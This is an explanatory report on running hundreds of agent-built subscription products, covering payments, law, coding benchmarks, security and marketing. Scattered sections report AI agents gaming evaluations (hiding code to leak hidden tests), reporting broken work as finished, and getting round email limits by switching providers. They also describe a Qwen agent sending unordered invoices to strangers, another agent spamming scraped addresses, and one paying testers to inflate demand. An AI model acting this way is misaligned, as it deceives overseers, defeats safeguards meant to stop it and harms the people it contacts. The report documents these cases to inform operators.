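Stripe's rules suggest that software products launched by an agent often cannot share one Stripe account. Stripe's *Multiple separate accounts* requires separate accounts for projects, websites and businesses that "operate independently from one another", but the accounts can share a legal entity, tax number and bank account. Stripe points out that a customer who bought from one business and sees another's name on a card statement may dispute the charge.

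The rule does not settle whether a fleet's products are independent. They have one owner and may share agents, code and support, like the products of an ordinary software company, but each may also have its own brand, domain and customers. An invoicing tool and a recipe app with different names look like separate businesses. The case for sharing an account is stronger for a group of office tools under one brand, and stronger still if they are on subdomains.

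If an operator does need hundreds of accounts, it is unclear how an agent should open them. Stripe tells customers who want to create many accounts automatically to build a platform with Connect, its product for marketplaces and similar businesses. However, Stripe's *Supported Organization setups* describes Connect as a way to serve third parties, and recommends another product, Organizations, for managing accounts with a common owner. A fleet's operator owns all the accounts and also wants to create them automatically, so it should ask Stripe which product to use before building anything.

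Business platforms fit the Connect model better because each customer owns a separate business. Locus, for example, builds and runs businesses for its customers and handles their card payments. It charges $50 a month, plus 5% of profits above $1,000 a month.

An operator could also set up a separate company for each product, so that a lawsuit over one would not normally threaten the others' assets. Delaware, a popular state for registering companies, charges a limited liability company $300 a year, so 300 companies would cost $90,000 a year before accounting fees. Each legal entity also needs its own Stripe account, according to Stripe's *Billing for a multi-entity business*, and a person would have to provide identity details for every account. For most small products, one company for all of them is more realistic.

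### Who owns the product and answers for it

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own a product, sign a contract in its own right or be sued, leaving aside attempts to create companies without human members. The domain, the accounts and the income belong to the operator.

The code is a partial exception, because it may belong to nobody. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, in a case about an image whose copyright application listed a machine as the only author. If the same reasoning applies to software, an operator may have no copyright in code that an agent wrote without human creative input. The operator can still keep the code secret on its own servers, but might be unable to stop a competitor from reusing any code that became public.

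In the US, an operator that gives an agent the power to accept terms will usually have to honour them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar provision, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

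The model law was written with programs that follow fixed instructions in mind, but its official comments allow for the possibility that software might one day act autonomously, and they leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Under the law, a customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave them no chance to correct the error and they promptly report it and return what they received. The law has no equivalent rule for an operator that regrets what its own agent agreed to.

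Courts and lawmakers have also rejected the idea that a defendant can avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Under a California law known as AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

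The operator also owes the taxes, which depend on its total sales. Many US states require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax on taxable products once their sales there pass a threshold, often $100,000 a year. One company's three hundred small products could together cross that threshold even if none came close alone. A company outside the EU that sells digital services to EU consumers generally owes value-added tax from the first sale. Stripe reports everything in an account as one entity's income, according to its *Multiple subsidiaries*, so using one account for several companies would confuse their records.

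For subscriptions, the US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from many online contracts within 14 days, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. An agent could build the necessary pages once and reuse them in every product.

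Data protection requires more continuing attention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In a fleet, that would be the operator, even if an agent chose the database and wrote the privacy policy. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. The controller normally has one month to answer a person who asks for a copy of their data or wants it deleted, and must report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of them. An operator with 300 products could therefore miss a legal deadline by not checking one product's mailbox.

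### When a product double-charges 300 customers

Suppose an operator has 300 products in one company, with 12,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. Two-thirds pay by Visa and the rest by Mastercard. One of the more successful products has 300 subscribers. In March, its billing code loses its connection, tries again and charges all 300 subscribers a second time. The agent that wrote the code had not added request labels like Porkbun's, which would have prevented the duplicate charges.

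If the operator notices the same day, the mistake is cheap. It refunds $3,000, which it was never entitled to keep. Processors often keep their fees on refunded payments, which would cost the operator $177 at a typical US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment. Some customers may still dispute the charge, but most will have no reason to.

In this case, the customers write to a support address, where an agent correctly files their messages under "billing disputes, needs a person", but nobody checks the folder. In April, the customers dispute the charges with their banks.

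If all 300 customers dispute the extra payment and the processor charges $15 per dispute, the operator loses $7,500, made up of $4,500 in fees and the original $3,000. If only half dispute it, the operator loses $3,750 and still owes the other customers $1,500. The agent could add to the loss if it reads the complaints late and refunds each customer's valid March payment after the bank has already returned the duplicate.

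The dispute rates depend on how the operator set up its accounts. Visa compares each month's disputes with the same month's payments, while Mastercard compares them with the previous month's.

| Arrangement | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| The product has its own account | 200 of 200 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All 300 products share an account and a name on card statements | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 100 of 4,100 (2.4%) |

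Both arrangements exceed Mastercard's threshold, but Mastercard charges no fine in the first month. Six months above the threshold would cost $17,000. Visa would not classify the seller as excessive, because 200 disputes is far below its threshold of 1,500. Visa may still charge fees at its lower "non-compliant" level, which is set at five disputes and 0.5%.

Sharing an account does not always produce the lower Visa rate. According to Stripe, Visa identifies a seller by the acquirer and the fixed part of the name on the card statement. If each product uses a different name, Visa treats each as a separate seller. If all the names start with the same words, Visa treats the products as one seller.

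The processor's response matters more than the fines. The processor might hold back 10% of the company's $120,000 monthly income for 90 days as a reserve. The operator would soon be waiting for about $36,000, twelve times the amount of the original mistake. If the processor closed a shared account, all 300 products would lose their card payments because of a fault in one product that brings in $3,000 a month.

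With separate accounts, the processor could close the one with the problem and leave the others open. But when an acquirer drops a seller for excessive chargebacks, it must report the seller to databases run by Visa and Mastercard. Listings last five years, and most processors automatically reject listed businesses or their principal owners, according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*. Only the acquirer that made the listing can ask for it to be removed or corrected.

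The other 299 products have the same company and owner, so the listing could prevent the operator from opening new accounts for any of them. It might also lead processors to review the accounts that remain open. Separate companies would not solve this if the same person owned them all. A merchant of record would deal with the chargebacks first, but it could recover the money from the operator and stop selling the operator's other products.

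The company still owes $10 to each customer who never contacts their bank. In the US, customers normally have 60 days from the statement to dispute a credit card billing error, but missing that deadline does not make the second charge valid. A regulator could also ask why the company charged people without their consent and then ignored them. In California, the company could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted alone.

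The card networks still count a dispute if the customer files it after receiving a prompt refund. Visa excludes disputes that sellers settle through certain early-resolution services, which can refund customers automatically. Catching the fault before customers complain would be better. A simple daily program could compare the number of charges with the number of subscribers and pause billing when they don't match.

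## Building and maintaining the software

Coding agents can now build and launch a small web product with little help, but keeping it working is harder for them. They sometimes break one part of a product while changing another, fail to notice, and report the job as finished. An operator with one product will probably hear about the fault from a customer, but one with a thousand products needs software to look for faults and people to deal with those that agents can't repair.

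### What a product needs besides its main feature

For an invoicing tool that sells to freelancers for $10 a month, turning a client's name and a list of hours into an invoice is a small programming job. To sell the tool, the operator also needs everything in this table, and each part continues to need work after the launch.

| Part | What it has to do | Work after launch |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Let customers sign in and keep them out of each other's data | Fix login problems, block intruders |
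| Billing | Start, renew and cancel subscriptions | Follow up failed cards, compare charges with subscribers |
| Data storage | Keep every customer's invoices | Convert old records when the product changes |
| Backups | Keep copies in another place | Check that the copies can restore the product |
| Monitoring | Raise an alert when the site or a payment fails | Find the cause |
| Security patches | Replace outside code that has known flaws | Install updates and check that nothing broke |
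| Support | Answer customers | Turn their complaints into repairs |

An agent can start from Stripe's subscription template, but it still has to write the rules that connect the parts, such as what happens to a customer's invoices when a card payment fails. The product needs patches even if nobody changes it, because a small web app often depends on hundreds of third-party packages, and researchers keep finding flaws in them.

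### From specification to live product

The agent starts from a specification, which describes what the product does and what counts as finished. The specification for the invoicing tool might limit free users to three invoices a month and let customers who cancel keep their access until the paid month ends. The agent has to guess anything the specification leaves out.

The agent then works in a loop, writing some code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. It also writes automated tests, which are small programs that check the product's behaviour. One test might create a free user, send three invoices and confirm that the tool blocks a fourth. When the tests pass, the agent puts the app on a private address, makes a pretend purchase in the payment system's test mode, then switches the app to its public domain and real payments.

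The weakness of this process is that the same agent writes the code and the tests. If it misreads "three invoices a month" as three for each client, it will probably write a test that expects the wrong limit, and the test will pass. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that agents submit work based on their own tests, which barely reduce the chance of a mistake.

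A person still has to pass the identity checks, and a careful operator also has someone read the specification and try the product before it charges customers. Trying it as a customer would take a few minutes and would catch the wrong invoice limit if the tester knew the correct one.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents' software ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

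The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A skilled developer could plausibly build a first version of the invoicing tool in that time, so a new micro-SaaS product is roughly within the range of current agents.

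The exact length is uncertain. METR warned in May that its earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the older data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated pace of improvement was much more robust.

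A tenfold increase in human time also adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30.

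Cheating complicates the measurements too. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. An operator who checks only whether tests pass could have the same problem, and should keep the most important tests where the agent cannot read or change them.

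The largest doubt is whether METR's results apply to most jobs, which are messier than its self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimated about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly five and eleven hours.

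Engineers at those companies work on huge, unusual systems and rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. A new invoicing tool has no history and resembles thousands of existing products, so METR's figures are the better guide to whether an agent can build it. The figures are less useful for judging work on the same tool a year later, when it has old customer data and has been changed many times.

Quality is harder to measure than completion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. A $10 tool may not need to meet that standard, but somebody still has to judge whether it is good enough to sell.

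### Whole web applications

Most coding tests involve changing an existing program. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) introduced FullStack-Bench, a benchmark in which agents build entire websites. The benchmark separately tests the frontend (the pages a visitor sees), the backend (the program on the server) and the database, with AI agents as judges.

The separate tests matter because general coding agents tended to build only the frontend. An invoicing tool made this way would look finished in a screenshot, but a customer's invoices would disappear when the page reloaded. Agents designed for web development did better. In the benchmark's own system, one agent clicked through the site as a visitor would, invented new tests along the way and traced errors to their source.

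*FullStack-Agent* appeared in February 2026 and reports experiments with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents perform in December. An operator could still use its method by requiring every new product to pass a test before launch that saves a record, reloads the page and finds the record again.

Live products show more directly that agents can build complete apps. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept projects that AI had started, where it had also written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. This left 9,041 applications. Of these, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 of the web apps were live.

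### Security flaws in apps built by agents

Deng and colleagues then audited a random sample of 200 of the live apps. Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging the many duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced left 2,125. Another agent examined the code and tried a harmless version of each attack on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those independently, leaving 1,186.

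The researchers found at least one flaw in 91% of the apps, and an average of about six per app. They rated 66% of the flaws as high or critical in severity. Many were access control failures, which let one user reach another's data. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information, and another flaw allowed an attacker to take full control of its server.

An agent can easily get access control wrong because the product still works for honest customers. Suppose the invoicing tool shows invoice 1041 at a web address ending in that number. If the agent forgot to make the tool check who owns each invoice, any customer could change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's invoice. A test would reveal this only if it had one customer try to open another's invoice.

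The 91% figure describes apps whose owners had published the code, and some of those owners may have cared less about security than a company selling subscriptions would. None of the study's research questions compares the apps with ones written by people, so the study can't show that agents are worse than human developers. The audit may also have missed flaws, so the true share could be higher.

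Deng and colleagues traced the flaws to weaknesses in agents' memory, objectives and knowledge, and tested several remedies. Asking the agent for software ready for real use and using a harness designed for security helped most, but neither removed the risk. A fleet's operator could still do more than most amateurs by setting up both once and applying them to every product.

The operator could also copy the audit, which used 2.85 billion tokens and 128 hours of computing for the 200 apps, or about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes each. Human review would be the bottleneck, since a thousand similar apps would produce over 6,400 findings for people to check. The researchers upheld 92% of the findings that reached them, so an operator could reasonably skip human review and tell agents to fix everything on the list, as long as something then checks that the repairs have not broken the product.

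### What happens over twenty changes

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, tested how well agents make repeated changes to the same software. Their benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, contains 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers made. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the whole project after each request, but the agent never receives the results.

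The table shows five of the ten models. The first column of results gives the success rate for single requests when the agent starts from the developers' own code.

| Model | Single requests completed | Chains fully working at the end | Chains with no mistake along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
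| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

Across all ten models, agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. Much of the difference arises because the chance of a failure grows with each request, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 requests in a row right. Small improvements on single requests therefore matter a great deal. From Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to Opus 5.5, released in September, the success rate rose by two percentage points on single requests and 27 points on chains.

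Mistakes also made later mistakes more likely, with requests on broken code failing about twice as often as requests on working code. Agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the tests that failed. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later change broke something that had worked.

Earlier benchmarks had found similar declines. *SWE-CI* (2026) reported in March that 20 models struggled to avoid breaking working features as a project evolved. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites another test in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. But *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that results from a sequence of tasks reflect both the difficulty of the later tasks and the state of the code, so the declines may simply mean that the later tasks were harder.

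Cuadron and Gupta addressed this by giving agents the same requests on different versions of the code. Requests that followed an unnoticed mistake were indeed harder than average, but agents' failure rate on them was 9–19 points lower when they started from the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code had passed every test, it was almost as good a starting point as the developers' code. As long as something catches the mistakes, an operator need not worry much that agents' code will be impossible to build on.

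A second AI model was a poor choice for checking whether changes were correct. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished changes, half of them wrong, and on average judged 53% correctly. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

A simple failure message from outside the agent worked better. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the basic message about three times. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which something broke along the way by 3–9 points.

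For a micro-SaaS product, the outside message could come from a failed payment, a customer's complaint or a program that signs up every hour and sends itself an invoice. In the double-charging example, the daily comparison of charges with subscribers would have produced one. Complaints arrive late, but they describe what is wrong.

BOBA-BENCH counts a whole chain as a failure if a single test fails, which is stricter than real customers would be, since few of them might notice the fault. In other ways it is easier than real maintenance. The projects run offline with their outside packages frozen, so agents never face an urgent patch, a supplier that changes its API or a database of real customers' records. All the projects are in Python, and many are small. BOBA-BENCH also did not test Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

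### The upkeep of a thousand products

An agent builds a product once, but the product needs maintenance for as long as it has customers. If an operator launches 50 products a month, the building work stays constant while the maintenance work grows with the number of live products.

Suppose each product needs one fix a month, which might be a security update, a repair or a small change that customers asked for. Suppose also that 5% of fixes fail, as in BOBA-BENCH when agents start from working code, and that a person needs 15 minutes to review a fix. If the operator closes nothing, the monthly work grows like this:

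| Month | Launches | Live products | Fixes | Failed fixes | Hours to review every fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 250 |

By month 20, reviewing every fix takes more than one and a half full-time workers, and the work will keep growing unless the operator starts closing products. Closing 5% of them each month from then on would offset the 50 monthly launches and keep the total at 1,000.

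The operator could save the 250 hours by reviewing nothing. If all 1,000 products start in working order and nobody notices the failures, about 460 will have had at least one failed fix after a year. Because fixes to broken products fail about twice as often, there will be about 72 failures in the twelfth month instead of 50. These figures are somewhat too high because they don't account for mistakes that agents occasionally repair by accident.

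AI reviewers with the error rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured would not solve the problem. A lenient reviewer would let through 39 to 48 of the 50 failed fixes each month. A strict reviewer would reject about 390 to 550 of the 950 good fixes, and a person or another agent would have to review those again.

Automatic checks on the live products are more promising. Suppose they catch all 50 failures each month and the agents, once told, repair 40% of them, which is within the range in BOBA-BENCH. People then have to fix the other 30. At an hour each, that takes 30 hours a month, an eighth of the time needed to review everything. If the checks catch only 80% of failures, people have 24 to fix, but ten new failures go unnoticed each month.

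The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A routine package update may fail much less often than a BOBA-BENCH request. A neglected product with four customers may not need a fix every month, while one that depends on someone else's website or API could need several fixes a month. The agents' model calls also cost money. In BOBA-BENCH, agents typically made 9 to 37 calls per request, so 1,000 fixes would take roughly 9,000 to 37,000 calls.

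An operator can make fewer separate fixes by building every product on the same code for accounts, billing and monitoring. An agent could then repair a flaw in the login system once and install the new version everywhere. But a bad repair would also reach every product, and a billing mistake could double-charge the customers of all 1,000. It would be safer to install each new version on ten products first, run the automatic checks for a day or two, and then update the rest. A security patch may be too urgent to wait that long, so a person would have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack.

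## Finding customers

A new product has no reviews, no links from other websites and no past customers to recommend it. Agents that can build a product in hours have struggled to find customers under these conditions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and bought ads that appeared 76 times. Eleven real people visited their websites, and nobody bought anything.

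A seller can reach buyers through five main channels, and somebody else controls each of them.

| Channel | Cost to the seller | Who decides | If thousands of similar products use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Little money, but often months of waiting | Search engines, mainly Google | Most pages rank too low for anyone to see |
| Paid advertising | A charge for each click or view | Advertising platforms, through identity checks and auctions | Clicks become more expensive |
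| Cold email | Very little per message | Email services, mailbox providers and recipients | Filters get stricter and fewer people reply |
| Marketplaces and launch sites | Often a free listing, then a share of sales | Store reviewers and site editors | Each product gets less time in view |
| Social media and communities | Free to post | Bot detection and moderators | Members ignore or ban promotion |

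Much of the evidence on these channels is anecdotal and comes from public logs kept by agents or their owners. Those who keep the logs choose what to report, and several use them to advertise the agent's product. An owner whose agent had found a cheap source of customers would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Search

An agent can cheaply write a page for every search that might lead to its product, such as "invoices for translators" or "invoices for plumbers". Getting Google to rank those pages is much harder, because Google treats links from other sites as a sign that a site is worth visiting, and a new domain has few of them.

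Tally, an AI agent, had $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000, and began by selling a $39 guide to running a business with an agent. At the end of its second day, it reported no sales and 24 visitors, all of whom had come directly rather than through a search engine (Tally, *A business with nobody at the desk*). By 12 October, day 15, it had switched to selling visual effects for the game engine Godot and had still earned nothing (Tally, 2026, *Week 2 of an AI-run business*). It had expected a free page about one of the effects to get 20 visits a week, but the page got about one.

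Two weeks is too short to judge how much search traffic a site will eventually get. The delay is a particular problem for a fleet, because an operator who closes weak products after two months would close many of them before search could have brought them any visitors.

Google also restricts the obvious way to use agents here, which is to mass-produce pages for search traffic. Since March 2024, its spam policies have banned "scaled content abuse", which means creating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether people or AI write them. Google's examples include using AI to produce many pages that add no value, and spreading content over several sites to hide its scale. Launching a thousand different tools, each with an honest description, would probably comply, but publishing 200 nearly identical articles for each tool probably would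 not.

Google's automated systems can rank offending pages lower or omit them from search results. Its reviewers can also take a "manual action" against a whole site. The owner gets a notice through Google's Search Console and can ask for a new review after fixing the problem. Moving to another domain is a poor solution because Google's policies also forbid using more sites to continue a violation. In April 2024, Google said that, by its own measurement, its new ranking and spam measures had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%.

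Even a page that ranks well may get fewer visitors than it once would have. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults' browsing in March 2025, people clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to search pages without an AI summary and on 8% of visits to pages with one. The *GEM Bench poster*, which presents research on advertising in AI answers, gives the same two figures as a fall in the click rate on traditional links. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

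### Paid advertising

Advertising can bring visitors on the first day. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The 15 businesses made 12 sales in 77 hours, all through Google Ads (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

The result does not prove that advertising is better than the alternatives, because the rules banned cold outreach and 77 hours left little time for search to bring in customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, worth $698 in total, and 1.7% of the people who clicked its advertisements bought something. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people.

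At an average sale of $63, a 1.7% purchase rate brings in about $1.08 per click, so a seller who pays more than that for a click loses money before any other expenses. At a 4% purchase rate, the seller could pay up to $2.54. Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 between them, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale. That total covers everything they bought, including advertising, but not the cost of running the model.

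Price made a large difference. Rescheck Desk, which prepares energy-code reports for building permits, made four sales worth $316 and lost $134. Santa Picked Up also made four sales, but they were worth less than $44, and the business lost $177. Most micro-SaaS products are priced closer to Santa Picked Up. At a 1.7% purchase rate, a $10-a-month subscriber who stays for 20 months would justify spending $3.40 per click. But each click brings in only 17 cents on average in the first month, so the operator has to pay for the advertising long before knowing whether customers will stay.

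Fable's purchase rate might improve with time. An advertiser normally tests different wording, stops paying for searches that bring no buyers and changes the page that visitors see. An agent can do all of this quickly, but with only four sales it can't tell whether one advertisement did better than another by chance.

The operator first needs an advertising account. Google requires advertisers to verify their identity, usually with an official document for a person or registration papers for a company. It pauses advertisers' accounts if they miss its deadline, and it publishes the names of verified advertisers. Meta also checks advertisers' identities, and StyleFits' agent could not pass those checks without a person. In an earlier 24-hour test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, login errors kept an agent from creating ads with either Apple or Meta.

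One verified company can advertise many products, so a fleet's operator would not need to repeat the check for each one. But as with a shared Stripe account, one agent's mistake can affect every product: a misleading advertisement could get the account suspended and stop all the advertising. Google said it suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, and it can extend a suspension to related accounts.

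Google sells ad space by auction. If a thousand sellers of invoicing tools bid for the same searchers, the price of a click rises to about what the most profitable sellers can afford. Cheaper software development makes this worse, because sellers can put the savings into higher bids. An operator with several similar products might even bid against itself.

### Cold email

Email suits agents because they can find addresses, personalize each message and send it without joining a community or passing an identity check for advertisers. JackMiniAI (2026), an agent selling a $29 guide, sent 124 cold emails. Most got no reply, and about a dozen got out-of-office messages. It puts the usual response rate at 1% to 5%, which would be one to six replies. Its nine sales came from what it calls organic interest and from a couple of LinkedIn posts.

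Other agents sent far more email and caused trouble. In Bottleneck Labs' test of seven agents, one running on Grok 4.5 started a résumé service called ApplyBoost. The agent collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News threads where job seekers had posted them for employers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Another agent, running on Qwen 3.8, offered paid reviews of people's code. When it reached its email provider's limit, it subscribed to a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it. It then turned to Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues an invoice, and sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a "legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent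 and cancelled the invoices.

The agent treated each limit as a technical fault to work around, although the limits existed to stop what it was doing. An operator whose only instruction to agents is to make money should expect some behavior like this. A fixed limit on the total number of messages sent through all providers, including invoices, would be safer than relying on each agent's judgment.

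In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act lets a company send marketing email to strangers without their consent. The message must have accurate sender details and an accurate subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per email, so a broken opt-out link in one product's emails could be expensive. An invoice for work that nobody ordered may also break laws against deceptive business practices.

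European law is stricter. A company generally needs consent before it sends marketing email to individuals, although it can write to existing customers about similar products. Rules on emailing companies vary by country. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a named person's email address is personal data even if the person has published it, and anyone can demand that a company stop using their data for marketing. An agent that collects addresses from a public forum usually can't tell which country each person lives in, so it can't know which rules apply.

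Mailbox providers can act much faster than regulators. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day to prove that the messages come from the stated domain and to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Senders must also keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. Gmail counts all of a domain's subdomains together toward the 5,000, so an operator who puts hundreds of products on subdomains to save on registration may become a bulk sender even if no single product sends much email.

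### Marketplaces and launch sites

A marketplace already has visitors and often handles payment too. Nyx's *I gave an AI agent $7* describes an agent with $7 in cryptocurrency that made two packs of AI prompts, one for founders and one for software developers, and put them on sale for $12 each within 15 hours. The sales sites Payhip and Gumroad rejected its temporary email addresses, but it eventually found an email service that Payhip had not blocked and opened a Payhip shop.

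The agent then submitted the products to several small directories that didn't require an account. The listings drew about 33 views and no sales, and the agent still had its $7. The agent wrote this account and included links to both products and a discount code. The account is more useful as a list of obstacles than as a test of demand, since even a good product would usually get no sales from 33 views.

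Tally had similar trouble with itch.io, a marketplace for games and game materials. The sign-up page blocked Tally's browser, and Tally's owner had not replied to a message since day 2. Tally sold the effects on its own site instead, which avoided the sign-up problem but lost the marketplace's visitors.

Other agents with products on sale also sold very little. According to Operation Talon, the log of an agent with a $200 budget, the agent published its first products within three days and made its first sale after nine days. The agent in Craft's *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks. 2 sales. $54* reported two sales in ten weeks. An operator who launches many products hopes that a few will succeed, but if nobody sees any of them, launching more won't show which products people want.

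The agents in these logs also tend to sell similar products, mostly guides to working with AI. Nyx sold prompts to founders, Tally sold a guide to operating a business with an agent, and JackMiniAI sold an "AI Operator's Guide". Chauncey, an agent with a target of $500,000, listed an "AI Operators Playbook" on Product Hunt, a site where people discover and vote on new products. Rogue Agents gives away a playbook on how AI agents work. On its second day, Tally found another agent selling kits like its own. That agent had been running for about 200 days and still reported no revenue.

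The agents probably converged because they had similar training, similar instructions and one subject they could write about from experience. People who publish logs about AI agents may also be unusually likely to have agents that sell to that audience. An operator who lets one model choose a thousand products should check how many of them are distinct.

App stores review products before they list them. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers to avoid "piling on" to a saturated category and warns that those who spam the store may lose their accounts. On Google Play, someone with a new personal account must test an app with at least 12 people for 14 days before publishing it. Company accounts are exempt, so this requirement would stop many hobbyists' agents but few operators with a registered business.

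App submissions to Apple were rising before agents could reliably build whole apps. Apple said it reviewed about 6.9 million submissions in 2023 and 7.7 million in 2024, an increase of 12%. It rejected about 1.9 million of the 2024 submissions. These figures include updates to existing apps, so they overstate the number of new products.

Getting listed is also much easier than being seen. The app in Bottleneck Labs' earlier test was already on the App Store when the agent took over, and it went from 61 users to 66 in a day. Launch sites can also show only a limited number of products on their front pages. If a site has room for 20 products a day and submissions grow from 100 a day to 1,000, the average product's chance of appearing falls from 20% to 2%. Editors then have to rely more on signs that are hard to fake, such as the maker's reputation, which a fleet's new brands don't have.

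### Social media and communities

Posting is free, but many communities try to keep out automated accounts and advertising. Nyx's agent could not open accounts on Reddit, Hacker News, X or Indie Hackers, a forum for people who run small online businesses. After its first week, Wren Collective counted five blocked channels and two that worked (*I Let an AI Agent Run a Real Business for 7 Days*).

A cooperative person can remove this obstacle in minutes. Bottleneck Labs' app helped people with digestive problems, and the agent asked the founder of a forum for irritable bowel syndrome patients if it could share the app there. He agreed. When a bot check blocked the agent, it asked him to post for it, and he agreed to that too. He might have been less willing to help if many agents had already asked.

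The same agent also paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app, which made the app look more popular than it was. Fake demand can mislead an operator as well as customers, because an operator who funds products according to their user numbers would give more money to an agent that paid for its users. US rules ban fake reviews and require people to disclose payment for an endorsement.

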